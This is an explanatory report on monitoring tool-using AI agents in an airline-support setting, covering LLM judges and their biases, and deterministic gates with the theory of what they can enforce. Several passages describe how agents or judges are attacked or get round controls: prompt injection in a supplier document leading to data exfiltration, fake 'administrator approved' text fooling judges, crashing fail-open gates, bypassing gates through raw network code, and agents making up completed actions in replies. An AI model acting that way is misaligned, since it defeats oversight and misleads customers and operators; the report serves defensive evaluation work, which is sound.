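An airline could test its judge on 100 sound cancellations and 100 copies with an older booking date. If the judge flags 70 copies and 10 originals, Δ is +0.60. If it flags only the copy in 62 pairs and only the original in 2, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The team would need to check that no other ground for cancelling applies to the copies, because a copy with another valid ground would still be a sound cancellation.

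### What the judge sees and what it must check

The two configurations differ in both the evidence and the instruction, so in October Mohammadi tested every combination. The table gives paired discrimination on the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged.

| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| **Sees only the request and reply** | 0 | −0.01 |
| **Sees every step** | +0.69 | +1.00 |

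The judge had to see the agent's steps, because a judge that reads only the reply cannot detect a missing eligibility check, whatever its instructions. The instructions also mattered. When the judge saw everything but was told to assess the reply, it flagged all 100 refunds that skipped the check or paid the wrong amount, but only 32 of 50 invented products and 6 of 50 wrong tool calls. When told instead to check each step, it found all 200 faults and flagged none of 141 clean runs.

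A team that adds tool results to its judge's input should therefore also revise the prompt. The instruction seems to have helped more when the step was less consequential, although this pattern comes from one model and four kinds of fault.

Even the step-checking judge was poor at comparing the final reply with the evidence. In one planted promise, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, although the trace contained no such cancellation. The judge checked all six steps of one run with this promise, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%. In the main test, it flagged an invented voucher all 8 times but flagged the other three promises in only one of 42 traces. Most of its explanations for the missed cases mentioned the reply, and at least 11 repeated the invented claim and accepted it. These results support asking the judge separately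 whether every statement in the reply has a source, as the cancellation rubric does, but Mohammadi did not test such a question.

Asking the judge three times and taking the majority verdict didn't help. It raised the time per trace from 10 to 30 seconds and left recall almost unchanged (84% compared with 86%). On 32 of the 42 invented promises that the majority missed, none of the three calls raised a flag.

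A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, had 99% recall because it flagged 397 of the 400 traces, including every clean one. Its F1 score was as high as 0.85 only because three quarters of the test traces were faulty, and its paired discrimination was about zero.

The code rules caught four of the six faults and raised no false alarms on the clean runs. They missed the redundant order lookup because no rule required the agent to read the policy. Mohammadi later wrote a rule that required the script's exact sequence of calls, and it caught all 50 of these faults. But when a language model ran the desk, the same rule flagged 27 of 47 runs that the other rules had passed. This is why Anthropic warns against testing for exact sequences.

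### How far planted faults resemble real ones

The perfect score on four faults comes from one synthetic support desk and a 14B judge. Each faulty trace has a single edit, while a real agent's mistakes often lead to others. In 75 traces, the edit also meant that the refund stated in the reply didn't match the one the agent had made, which gave the step-checking judge a second clue.

Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 requests at the desk. Code found 13 defective runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same set of tests. In all seven runs it missed, the final reply read as if the agent had resolved the case, whereas the planted early stops always used an obvious holding message. Thirteen runs is a small sample, but the gap is large enough that a team shouldn't use recall on planted faults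 directly in the Rogan-Gladen formula.

The clean set is also small. With no false alarms in 100 runs, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of live runs were defective, the step-checking judge's precision could be anywhere from about 55% to 100%.

A software update also changed the figures. Between August and October, Mohammadi installed a newer version of the program that runs the model, but kept the same model and prompt. The reply-only judge's recall on the four hidden faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, and it flagged 23 of the same 100 clean runs, down from 33. Its paired discrimination stayed at zero. The step-checking judge gave the same verdict before and after the update on 392 of 400 traces. Teams that host their own judge therefore need to recheck it after updating the serving software, as they would after changing the model.

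### Damaged traces in BabelJudge

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a related test in which the judge sees the original and damaged traces together and picks the better one. It defines nine kinds of damage, shown here with examples from the airline.

| Change to the trace | Example | How code could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Alters an argument | The agent cancels a different reservation | Compare the number with the customer's request |
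| Removes a required argument | The call has no reservation number | Check the tool's specification |
| Adds a meaningless argument | The call includes an unknown field | Check the tool's specification |
| Swaps one tool for another | The agent looks up the booking instead of cancelling it | Check the final state |
| Adds an undefined tool | The agent calls a made-up check_refund_rules | Check the list of tools |
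| Drops a step | The agent cancels without looking up the booking | Require the earlier call |
| Alters a tool result | The trace contains the wrong booking date | Compare it with the database record |
| Cuts the run short | The agent never cancels an eligible booking | Check the final state |
| Repeats steps | The agent looks up the same booking three times | Count identical calls |

KC has published no judge results for any of these nine changes, so the closest figures by type are Mohammadi's for wrong tools, invented arguments, skipped checks and early stops. The side-by-side format also makes the task easier than monitoring, because a judge can find the fault by comparing the two traces, whereas a live trace has no correct copy to compare it with.

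In the airline example, code could detect all nine changes, so a team that has written those checks needn't worry if a judge misses them. The team has more reason to test the judge on faults that depend on language, such as accepting an illness the customer never mentioned, but BabelJudge's changes don't cover these.

KC tested a small judge, Qwen2.5 7B, by having it choose between an ordinary text and a damaged version with missing or shuffled sentences, altered numbers, deleted names, or padding made of repeated sentences. The judge chose the undamaged text 82% of the time in English, 84% in Hindi, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. It chose the padded text in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones. The differences between languages are rough because each language had only ten source texts, but they still give an airline with customers in several languages a reason to calibrate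 its judge in each.

In Swahili, the judge gave the same verdict in both orders on 48% of pairs. Its overall lean towards one position was only 8 points because its errors went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Measuring only the average lean would have missed most of this instability.

### Position bias in newer judges

Newer judges still show the position bias that Zheng and colleagues described in 2023, but its size and direction vary widely. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first answer's win rate departs from 50% when judges see each pair in both orders. On MT-Bench, the departure ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Reasoning and frontier models generally did better than small, cheap ones, but models from the same family could differ greatly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a departure of 12.5 points.

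*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five judges, including the same Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method probably explains the difference, because Soumik showed each judge two identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict. Position may matter more when two different answers are close in quality.

The same model can also favour different positions in different tests. When GPT-4o-mini compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on their order in 329 pairs. It chose the summary shown second in both orders in 273 of those pairs, and the one shown first in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the strongest lean in that paper, choosing the summary shown second in both orders in 794 of 908 such pairs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), however, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A team can't correct for position by looking up a model's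 usual bias, so it has to test the judge on its own task.

*Tampered ML* (2026) suggests that the order in which a judge sees two options affects whether it acts on a flaw. Judges compared a sound research design with a copy containing a planted flaw, and often picked the sound one in only one of the two orders. When they did, Claude Opus 4.6's explanation for the correct verdict identified the planted flaw 92% of the time and Haiku 4.5's did so 76% of the time, according to another model that checked the explanations. Most of these correct verdicts were therefore not lucky guesses. When the two orders give different verdicts, a reviewer should probably read both explanations before recording a tie.

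Most live monitoring scores one trace at a time, so position bias between answers matters mainly when a team compares two versions of its agent. But the order of items within a rubric may also affect the verdict. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests this by rotating the score options, and separately the criteria, so that each appears equally often in every position. A team could rotate "yes", "no" and "insufficient evidence" in the same way on its calibration set and count how often the judge's answer changes.

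### Length, style and the judge's own model family

Soumik tested whether judges prefer longer answers by lengthening answers to nearly three times their size without improving them. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one, so an unbiased judge scores 0. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) showed no clear preference, because 50 pairs are too few to distinguish their scores from zero. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five judges preferred the longer one in at least 88% of cases.

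Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five judges preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while the fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. On a smaller sample, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73–97% of the time. If an airline's new prompt makes the agent format its messages more neatly, a judge that grades overall quality may report an improvement even though the agent makes as many forbidden cancellations as before.

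The evidence on self-preference is less clear. When Soumik's judges compared answers from Gemini and Claude, they did not consistently favour their own model family. Soumik also cites Yang and colleagues, who found that self-preference was not strongly related to a judge's ability. A team therefore can't assume that a stronger judge is neutral towards an agent built on the same model.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

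Soumik tested several remedies on 400 pairwise comparisons from MT-Bench, measuring agreement with human preferences. Running each comparison in both orders and calling a tie when the verdicts differed raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement by 4.7 points, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Requiring step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 7.3 points.

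The most effective method combined swapped order, reasoning and a five-part rubric. It added 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama. Llama's gain was not significant after correction, and the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and could be chance. Flash ended at 71% agreement for about $0.001 per comparison, and Claude at 69.5% for $0.015.

A reduction in position bias may not be the main reason for these gains, since Soumik had measured so little of it. Calling a tie on every disagreement also produces more ties, which count as correct whenever the human label is a tie. The method has no direct equivalent for a judge that reads a single trace, but the instruction to reason step by step does.

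Using a judge from another model family is reasonable if self-preference is the concern. It offers limited protection against other errors, because the nine different judge models discussed earlier made many of the same mistakes. A team can check the benefit by running the current judge and the new one on the same calibration traces and counting the defects that only the new one finds.

There is even less direct evidence for binary criteria. Soumik's rubric used scores from 1 to 5, while Mohammadi's judges all gave a faulty-or-clean verdict, so neither study compares the two formats. Ning and colleagues obtained high agreement from narrow pass-or-fail criteria combined with reference answers. Binary criteria have other advantages, but a team can't count on them to remove a judge's bias.

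### Judges that gather evidence

Better instructions can't supply a fact that is missing from the trace. If the trace omits the booking date, a judge must either receive the reservation record or look it up. A judge with a fixed context decides from the trace and whatever else the team has put in its prompt. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative, an agent-as-a-judge, which can plan checks, call tools and remember intermediate results.

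A later version of the survey gives a more exact definition. You and colleagues write a fixed-context verdict as J(x, C), where x is the trace and C the supplied context. An agentic judge instead starts from a state s₀ that contains the trace. At each step it takes an action aₜ, such as a database query, receives a result oₜ and updates its state:

sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ).

The judge bases its verdict on the final state. For the forbidden cancellation, it might first query the reservation and find the date of 12 May, then check the insurance and the flight status before failing the run. The team can fix these checks in advance or let the judge choose the next one based on what it has found. Repeating the same overall judgement in several calls and taking a vote does not meet the definition.

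In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit on 155 tasks and 516 traces involving web research, files, Postgres databases and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed each run to recreate its final state, which the agentic judge could inspect. Successful office runs usually have fewer steps than failed ones, so the benchmark includes long successes and short failures to stop judges from relying on length.

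Access to tools raised the judges' average F1 score substantially, by 0.13 to 0.72, but they still made many mistakes. Shi and colleagues label success as 1 and failure as 0, and an F1 score doesn't measure how many failures a judge caught. Only two models served as agentic judges. For the file and database tasks, the labels came from scripts that checked the final state, followed by a manual review. A team that can write such a script has little reason to use an agentic judge for the same check.

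*OpenComputer* (2026) compares a hard-coded check of the application's state with a two-stage judge on 120 computer-use tasks. The check matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the judge matched it on 95. The judge searched the trace for the steps most relevant to each criterion and then assessed them, but it could not query the application. In terminal tasks, for example, it received only the part of the output visible on the screen. Searching a trace more carefully therefore does not make up for a lack of access to the final state.

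You et al. also found no general advantage for agentic judges on benchmarks of answer pairs. On JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, the best agentic judge scored 66.7% and the best fixed-context judge 67.7%, while the other agentic judges scored between 45% and 52%. On RM-Bench, one agentic judge led clearly with 83.7%, but the others scored below all the fixed-context models. The judges differed in training as well as in tool use, and many of the benchmark questions need no outside evidence, so these results provide little evidence about how judges handle traces with missing facts.

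Each extra check adds cost and delay, as Phan and colleagues found with a grader that made several calls per trace. An agentic judge may also need to run several rounds of queries one after another. This is usually too slow for checking every live conversation, but it may be worthwhile for a sample or for traces where a cheaper judge lacks evidence.

Agentic judges also make new kinds of mistakes. You et al. list checking the wrong claim, retrieving weak search results, misreading tool output and, in groups of judges, agreeing on a wrong answer. A judge with memory can carry a mistake into later cases. Its verdict may then look well supported because it cites a query, even though that query was wrong.

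Timing is a particular risk in the airline case because the records may change before the judge checks them. Suppose the agent wrongly cancels the booking on 15 May and the airline cancels the flight the next day. A judge that queries the database on the night of 16 May finds a cancelled flight and concludes that the customer was entitled to cancel. It needs the records as they stood on 15 May. *AJ-Bench* provides these by replaying the run, but a live database may not keep them.

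Tool access also creates a security risk, because a customer's message can contain instructions aimed at the judge. A judge that can call cancel_reservation could repeat the damage it was meant to detect, so its tools should be read-only and limited to the relevant customer's records. In this case the judge hardly needs to look anything up, because code can save the relevant records when the agent acts and add them to the judge's prompt. An agentic judge makes more sense for work such as investigating a cloud incident, where nobody can list the relevant logs in advance.

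## What a deterministic gate can guarantee

A gate can stop the forbidden cancellation before it happens. Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject.

The function may read the database but can't change it.

### A gate for cancellations

In pseudocode, a gate for the airline's cancellation rule could look like this:

```
cancellation_gate(tool_name, args, state):
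    if tool_name is not "cancel_reservation":
        return allow

    r = state.reservation(args.reservation_id)

    if r does not exist:
        return reject("No such reservation.")
    if the customer has flown part of r:
        return reject("Trip already started. Transfer to a person.")

    if state.now - r.booked_at <= 24 hours:    return allow
    if the airline cancelled a flight in r:    return allow
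    if r.cabin is business:                    return allow

    if r.has_insurance:
        return reject("A person must check the customer's reason.")
    return reject("Not eligible: booked over 24 hours ago, no insurance.")
```

The insurance line is a compromise, because the database doesn't contain the customer's reason for cancelling. The team could add a "reason" argument to cancel_reservation, but the agent would fill it in, and the gate would then depend on the model whose mistakes it is supposed to catch.

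On 15 May, the agent proposes to cancel the customer's reservation. The software that runs the agent passes the call to the gate, which reads the true booking date, finds no other ground for cancelling and rejects the call, so cancel_reservation never runs and the reservation stays active. The agent receives the reason for the rejection where it would normally see the tool's result. The customer's claim that she booked that morning makes no difference, because the gate never reads the conversation.

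The agent can now explain the refusal or propose something else, but it may also repeat the same call. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed in all five runs. The software should therefore count rejections and hand the conversation to a person after two or three. If a tool has several gates, they run in order, and the agent receives the reason from the first one that rejects the call.

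The gate controls only the tool call, so the team still needs a grader to catch a false closing message.

### Six kinds of check

| Kind of check | What the gate needs besides the call | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and types | The tool's specification | Reject a cancellation with no reservation number |
| Permission list | The identity of the agent or customer | Reject a change to another customer's booking |
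| Limit on spending or repetition | A running total | Reject a refund that takes a customer's total for the day above $500 |
| Rule over current state | The database record | Reject the cancellation of 15 May |
| Rule over the order of events | A log of the run | Reject a change to a record the agent has not read |
| Rule over where data came from | A record of what influenced the call | Reject an email to an outside address if the agent has read both an untrusted document and a confidential file |

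For the limits and the last two kinds of rule, "current state" has to include some history. A limit on each refund wouldn't stop an agent from paying $49 twenty times, so the gate must keep a total. It also needs the date from a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied the date itself could falsely report a new day whenever it reached the limit.

### Rules over provenance and several agents

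Whether an email is harmless or a leak may depend on what the agent read before writing it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which records each run as a graph. The nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results, and an edge leads from each node to any later node it may have influenced.

In FORGE's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary. The document contains an instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and tries to send the email. FORGE labels the document as untrusted and the file as sensitive, and passes each label to every later event that depends on the labelled item. The email therefore gets both labels, and a rule blocks any external email that has both. The rule blocks the email even if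 the model never recognises the attack.

FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. For any finite set of facts, Datalog always finishes and gives the same answer. The graph is less exact, because FORGE assumes that a model's message depends on everything in the history the model received. It therefore blocks the email even if the text contains nothing from the confidential file. A missing edge is more dangerous, because the rule is then checked without that part of the run.

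The graph is especially useful when several agents work at once. Suppose a supervisor approves one refund while another agent prepares a second. In a log sorted by time, the approval comes before the second refund, although the agent preparing it never received the approval. In FORGE's graph no path connects the two, so a rule that requires an approval among a refund's causes will block the second refund. Palumbo and colleagues apply a similar rule to a group of agents that study drug side effects. An agent can query the US drug-label database only if it has obtained approval in its current session and is working for a user with the right role.

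FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect and the facts given to the rules describe the run correctly.

### What a monitor can enforce in principle

All these gates work by refusing an action. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed a monitor that watches a program step by step and stops it when the next step would break the policy. He showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite step, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation.

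In Schneider's argument, a monitor observes only a single run, so the policy must be one that each run obeys or breaks regardless of other runs. The monitor also can't observe future steps, so it has to stop a run that is in violation now, even if later steps would have repaired it. It must do so after a finite number of steps, because some runs never end and it can't wait until the end to judge them.

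One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where the program may do anything, and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. From then on it allows every step except sending.

The ban on ineligible cancellations is a safety property, because the violation happens at the moment of the call. The requirement that every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it is not a safety property, because the refund could still arrive no matter how long the customer has waited. A gate can therefore stop the agent from paying refunds the airline doesn't owe, but it can't make the agent pay refunds the airline does owe. A 24-hour deadline would turn the requirement into a safety property, since a missed deadline can't be undone. A gate still couldn't enforce it, because refusing actions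 can't prevent the deadline from passing without a refund.

A monitor also cannot enforce secrecy exactly. Whether an agent's replies reveal a secret depends on how they would have differed if the secret had been different, and a monitor has access only to what actually happened. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule instead. FORGE's ban on emails that might depend on a confidential file seems to be such a rule, which would explain why it also blocks some harmless emails.

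Monitors that enforce safety properties can run in series and enforce all their policies at once, so adding a gate never weakens the others. But an added gate can block more legitimate work, and even a gate that rejects every call counts as safe. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) therefore require a monitor to be both sound, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves runs that already obey the policy.

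They also study a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can hold actions back and insert new ones. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002) had already analysed monitors with these abilities. An edit automaton can make an action appear to the program to have succeeded while holding it in a buffer, then release it once the whole sequence is valid, much as a database handles a transaction.

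This lets it enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. It holds each payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releases both, so a payment without a confirmation does not go through.

Ligatti and colleagues show that this method works for any policy under which an endless run is valid exactly when it keeps reaching points where everything so far is valid. They call these policies renewal properties, and every safety property is one. A rule that every opened file must eventually be closed is not a renewal property. A program that always opens the next file before closing the last one obeys this rule, but it always has a file open, so the monitor can never safely release the buffer.

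Buffering also fails when someone outside has to see the action. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email. A monitor can't pretend to send it, wait for the reply and then decide that the program should never have sent it.

### What changes when the program is an agent

Many of an agent's actions are like that email. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines four ways agents differ from the programs in the older theory: their actions may be irreversible, they handle unlimited data, some rules depend on a fallible judgement, and untrusted text can influence what they do.

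The edit automaton loses its advantage when actions are irreversible. Ray proves that a gate can then be both sound and transparent only for a safety property, and only if it can recognise from the history which next steps would break the rule. Under the payment rule, blocking a payment disrupts any run in which the confirmation would have followed, but if the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come. Ray also shows that replacing the action with another one, or deciding at random, doesn't let a gate enforce any more policies.

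A team can sometimes change the tools instead. If a refund stays a draft until the confirmation has gone out, the rule becomes "no final refund without an earlier confirmation", which is a safety property that a gate can enforce.

Within this range, the guarantee covers every possible sequence of proposed actions, including those from an agent that is following instructions hidden in a document. An attacker can influence what the agent proposes, but the gate will still reject every forbidden step, as long as the facts the gate relies on are correct and the attacker can't change them.

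When data is unlimited, rules are harder to check in advance than to enforce. A gate can enforce a daily payment limit for any number of recipients by keeping one total per recipient per day. A team might also want to know in advance whether its rules can ever reject anything. Ray proves that no program can always answer this if the rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero, because such rules can imitate any computation.

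The question can be answered for simpler rules, in which counters only go up and each is compared with a fixed limit. To find out whether any recipient could exceed the limit, a checker needs to follow only one recipient and can treat all totals above the limit alike. Such rules cover spending caps, quotas, logging in before access, and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. This is a good reason to keep rules simple, because without such a check, a rule that can never fire because of a typing error looks the same as one nobody has broken.

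A gate's guarantee is weaker when it depends on a fallible judgement. For example, a model usually has to decide whether an email contains personal data, and it will have a miss rate and a false-positive rate. Lowering one by moving the threshold normally raises the other. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the lowest false-positive rate that any rule can achieve at a given miss rate with the same information, so the gate needs more information to do better than that.

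The chance of at least one miss also grows with each forbidden action an agent proposes during a run. If a manipulated agent proposes ten and the gate has an independent 5% chance of missing each, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Past logs may not show how many legitimate actions such a gate will block, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Ray gives the example of two agents that behave identically without a gate. Suppose the first action of each is forbidden half the time and the judge can't detect when. A gate that must never let a violation through has to block every first action. After that, one agent does nothing forbidden, while the other proposes a new action that is also forbidden half the time, so the gate must block that too. On average, the gate blocks 0.5 legitimate actions per run for the first agent and 1 for the second,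 although their ungated logs look the same. A team therefore has to run the agent with the gate in place to measure its effect. In 389 paired reruns, one of Ray's model-based gates stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 other attacks succeeded only with it.

Untrusted text can also mislead the judge directly. When Ray added 16 tokens claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The test used short instructions instead of full tool calls, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a real agent. A gate that reads only the booking record would be unaffected by such a claim.

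### What conformal risk control promises

Conformal risk control is a way to choose the threshold of a model-based gate so that its average miss rate stays below a target. The team collects n known violations and has the judge score them. It then picks the threshold that blocks the least while satisfying

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where m is the number of these violations the gate would allow and α is the target. The extra 1 counts the next, unseen violation as a miss. The method makes no assumption about how the judge's scores are distributed, and it works for small samples.

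The guarantee does not limit false alarms, however. For a target miss rate of 5%, the team needs at least 19 violations for calibration, even if the gate misses none of them. With fewer, the guarantee holds only if the gate blocks every request. Ray calibrated 23 judges on half of 35 violations at a time, which is too few, so at the 5% target every judge had to block every request. At a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed only about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate requests.

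The target is also harder to meet for whole runs. To keep the chance of an unsafe run below 5% over ten steps, the simplest method sets a target of 0.5% per step, which requires at least 199 known violations. Ray shows that a team can avoid this stricter per-step target by calibrating on complete runs, but those runs must be representative of future ones.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping known violations with future ones would not change any probabilities. A new version of the agent can break this assumption, and so can an attacker who learns what the judge misses. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by up to η per step, Ray's limit on the chance of an unsafe run rises from δ to δ + Hη, where H is the number of steps. With δ at 5%, ten steps and an η of 20 points, the limit is above 100% and therefore useless.

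Even when the assumption holds, conformal risk control guarantees only an average miss rate. An unlucky calibration set can produce a gate that misses more violations than the target allows, and the miss rate for a rare kind of violation can be high even when the average is low. It is therefore a sensible way to set a threshold but a poor substitute for an exact rule where the team can write one.

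### Where "deterministic" stops helping

One of Reddy and colleagues' gates was meant to block baggage changes that broke the airline's policy. It was consistent, but 40 of the 42 calls it rejected were part of the correct solution. Another of their gates had a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool itself would have accepted. Teams therefore need to measure a gate's precision, as they would a judge's. This is easier for a gate, because the team can replay old calls against the records as they stood at the time and read every rejection.

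The state a gate reads can also be out of date. Suppose a customer has two chats open and asks for a $300 refund in each. Both gates read a total of $0 for the day, both allow the refund, and the customer receives $600 despite the $500 daily limit. The team can prevent this by making the check and the payment part of one database transaction, for example inside the refund tool.

FORGE has a related problem with events that arrive late, so it waits until its rule engine has received everything recorded as influencing the proposed action. Palumbo and colleagues say it can still miss events if a single monitored function starts several tasks at once.

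An agent may also reach the same result in a way the gate doesn't cover. Schneider warns that a ban on sending messages works only if someone has found every way to send one, including those deep in the system. FORGE covers tool calls in several agent frameworks and requests made through two common web libraries, but code that opens its own network connection bypasses it. An agent that can run arbitrary code therefore also needs restrictions on its network access. The airline should also check its ordinary tools for gaps. If the agent can issue vouchers without a gate, it could compensate the customer for a cancellation it wasn't allowed to make.

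The agent must also be unable to change the gate or the data it checks. If a tool lets the agent edit the booking date, the agent can make any reservation eligible without changing the gate's code.

Finally, some rules look deterministic but depend on a model's judgment. Suppose the airline waives a fee when a customer is distressed. The code may be "if distressed, allow", but a model has to decide whether the customer is distressed. Its answer may vary between calls, and a customer who knows the rule can feign distress. FORGE can use classifiers in its rules. Once a threshold has turned a classifier's score into yes or no, the rule treats the result as a fact, so the gate is only as reliable as the classifier. For the insurance rule, instead of relying on a classifier, the airline could have an employee check the medical certificate and record the result in a database field for the gate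 to read.

### Failing open and failing closed

A gate can also crash or time out before it returns a decision. The gate fails open if the system then allows the call, and fails closed if the system blocks it. Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open and record the error, so that faults in the gates would not block legitimate calls. That makes sense in an experiment on a simulated airline, but the guarantee then holds only while the gate is working.

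Suppose the airline's agent proposes 300 cancellations a day, 10% of them forbidden, and the gate times out on 1% of calls. Failing open would let through about two forbidden cancellations a week, while failing closed would transfer about 19 eligible customers a week to a person. Failing closed is therefore cheaper if a wrongly granted cancellation costs the airline more than nine times as much as an unnecessary transfer.

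This calculation assumes that timeouts happen at random. Someone who discovers how to crash a gate that fails open could get forbidden actions through whenever they want. A gate that fails closed would prevent this, but a database outage would then stop every cancellation until the database recovered or staff took over.

The way a team writes its rules can have the same effect as this setting. Datalog treats any fact it can't establish as false. If FORGE loses the record that a document is untrusted, a rule that blocks emails based on untrusted documents will let the email through. If it loses the record of an approval, a rule that allows refunds only with approval will block the refund. FORGE supports both kinds of rule and lets teams choose, for each deployment, what happens when no rule applies. But it always rejects a request if it can't verify who is making it.

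For actions that are hard to reverse, such as refunds and cancellations, it is safer to require proof of eligibility and fail closed. The airline could let simple lookups fail open, as long as a separate permission check still limits the agent to the customer's own records.

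## Experiments with gates around tool-using agents

A gate can guarantee that a forbidden call never runs, but what the agent does after the rejection depends on the model. Several experiments from 2026 compare how well agents with and without gates serve customers.

### Why the airline tasks suit the question

Most of these experiments use τ²-bench, whose 50 airline tasks resemble the forbidden cancellation example. Reddy and colleagues list five conditions that a benchmark must meet to test these gates. The agent's tool calls must have machine-readable arguments, and the tools must carry out calls that the policy forbids. Code must be able to determine from the call and the database whether the call breaks each rule. The benchmark must check the final database, and its tasks must encourage agents to break the policy.

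Few benchmarks meet the last condition. WorkBench, a simulated workplace, came closest after Reddy and colleagues wrote a policy for it, but its requests are cooperative, and only one of five trial gates fired. The team found no second benchmark that met all five conditions, so their positive result comes from one domain.

### Four gates around a small model

Reddy and colleagues ran gpt-4o-mini on each airline task five times with gates and five times without. The four gates rejected ineligible cancellations, checked baggage changes, blocked changes to the number of passengers, and blocked changes to any record the agent hadn't read. The gates gave the agent warnings it otherwise lacked, since 78% of its observed failures had raised no tool error.

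Success rose from 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%), a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 21.2). A replication with 15 new random seeds per task produced a gain of 12.3 points. The share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded rose from 8% to 26%.

One task closely matches the forbidden cancellation because the customer gives a false booking time to get a refund. Agents with the gates passed it in all 16 runs, while agents without them passed it in at most one of 16.

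The replication makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it used the same 50 tasks. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the tasks built around that policy, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

### How often gates fire, and what happens when they do

A gate can change a run only if it rejects something. The overall gain is therefore roughly

Δ ≈ p × Δ_fire,

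where p is the share of tasks on which a gate fires and Δ_fire is the gain on those tasks. The table splits the results this way, and adds a test of the same gates on the stronger gpt-5.2.

| | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which a gate fired | 26 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Success on those tasks, without and with gates | 13.8% → 33.1% | 33.3% → 66.7% |
| Success on the other tasks | 46.7% → 51.7% | 76.9% → 74.4% |
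| Success on all tasks | 29.6% → 42.0% | 61.2% → 71.6% |

For gpt-4o-mini, tasks where a gate fired account for 10.0 of the 12.4 points (0.52 × 19.2). The other 2.4 points come from tasks where no gate fired and could easily be chance. For gpt-5.2, tasks where a gate fired add 12.0 points and the rest subtract 1.6.

The stronger model thus triggered the gates on fewer tasks but gained more when it did, perhaps because it was better at finding a permitted alternative. But nobody has replicated the gpt-5.2 result, and the 95% interval for its overall gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. On three tasks where a gate fired, gpt-5.2 did worse than without gates.

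The gain also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On eight tasks with many policy violations, the gain in the same gpt-4o-mini runs was 30 points. A team can estimate p for its own agent by logging what the gates would reject before letting them block anything.

### One gate at 100% precision and another at 5%

Reddy and colleagues counted a rejected call as a correct rejection if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided that call. They audited the four gates and a fifth candidate, a rule for basic economy bookings, and then removed each gate from the set of five to see how success changed.

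| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision | Change in success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

They conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain, because it was the only gate whose removal lowered success. This is plausible, but removing it lowered success by only 2 points, and the paper gives no intervals for these changes. Removing the passenger gate, which had made no wrong rejections, appeared to raise success by 4 points, so some of these differences may well be noise. A run with only the cancellation gate would be a better test.

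The precision figures are more reliable, although many of the 161 rejections come from repeated runs of the same tasks. They also show why a team has to check each gate separately. The five gates together were right in 257 of 320 rejections, and that overall rate of 80% would have hidden the baggage gate's 40 mistakes.

### Giving the agent a reason

When one of these gates rejects a call, the agent also receives the reason, so part of the gain may come from the explanation. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested rejections with and without an explanation.

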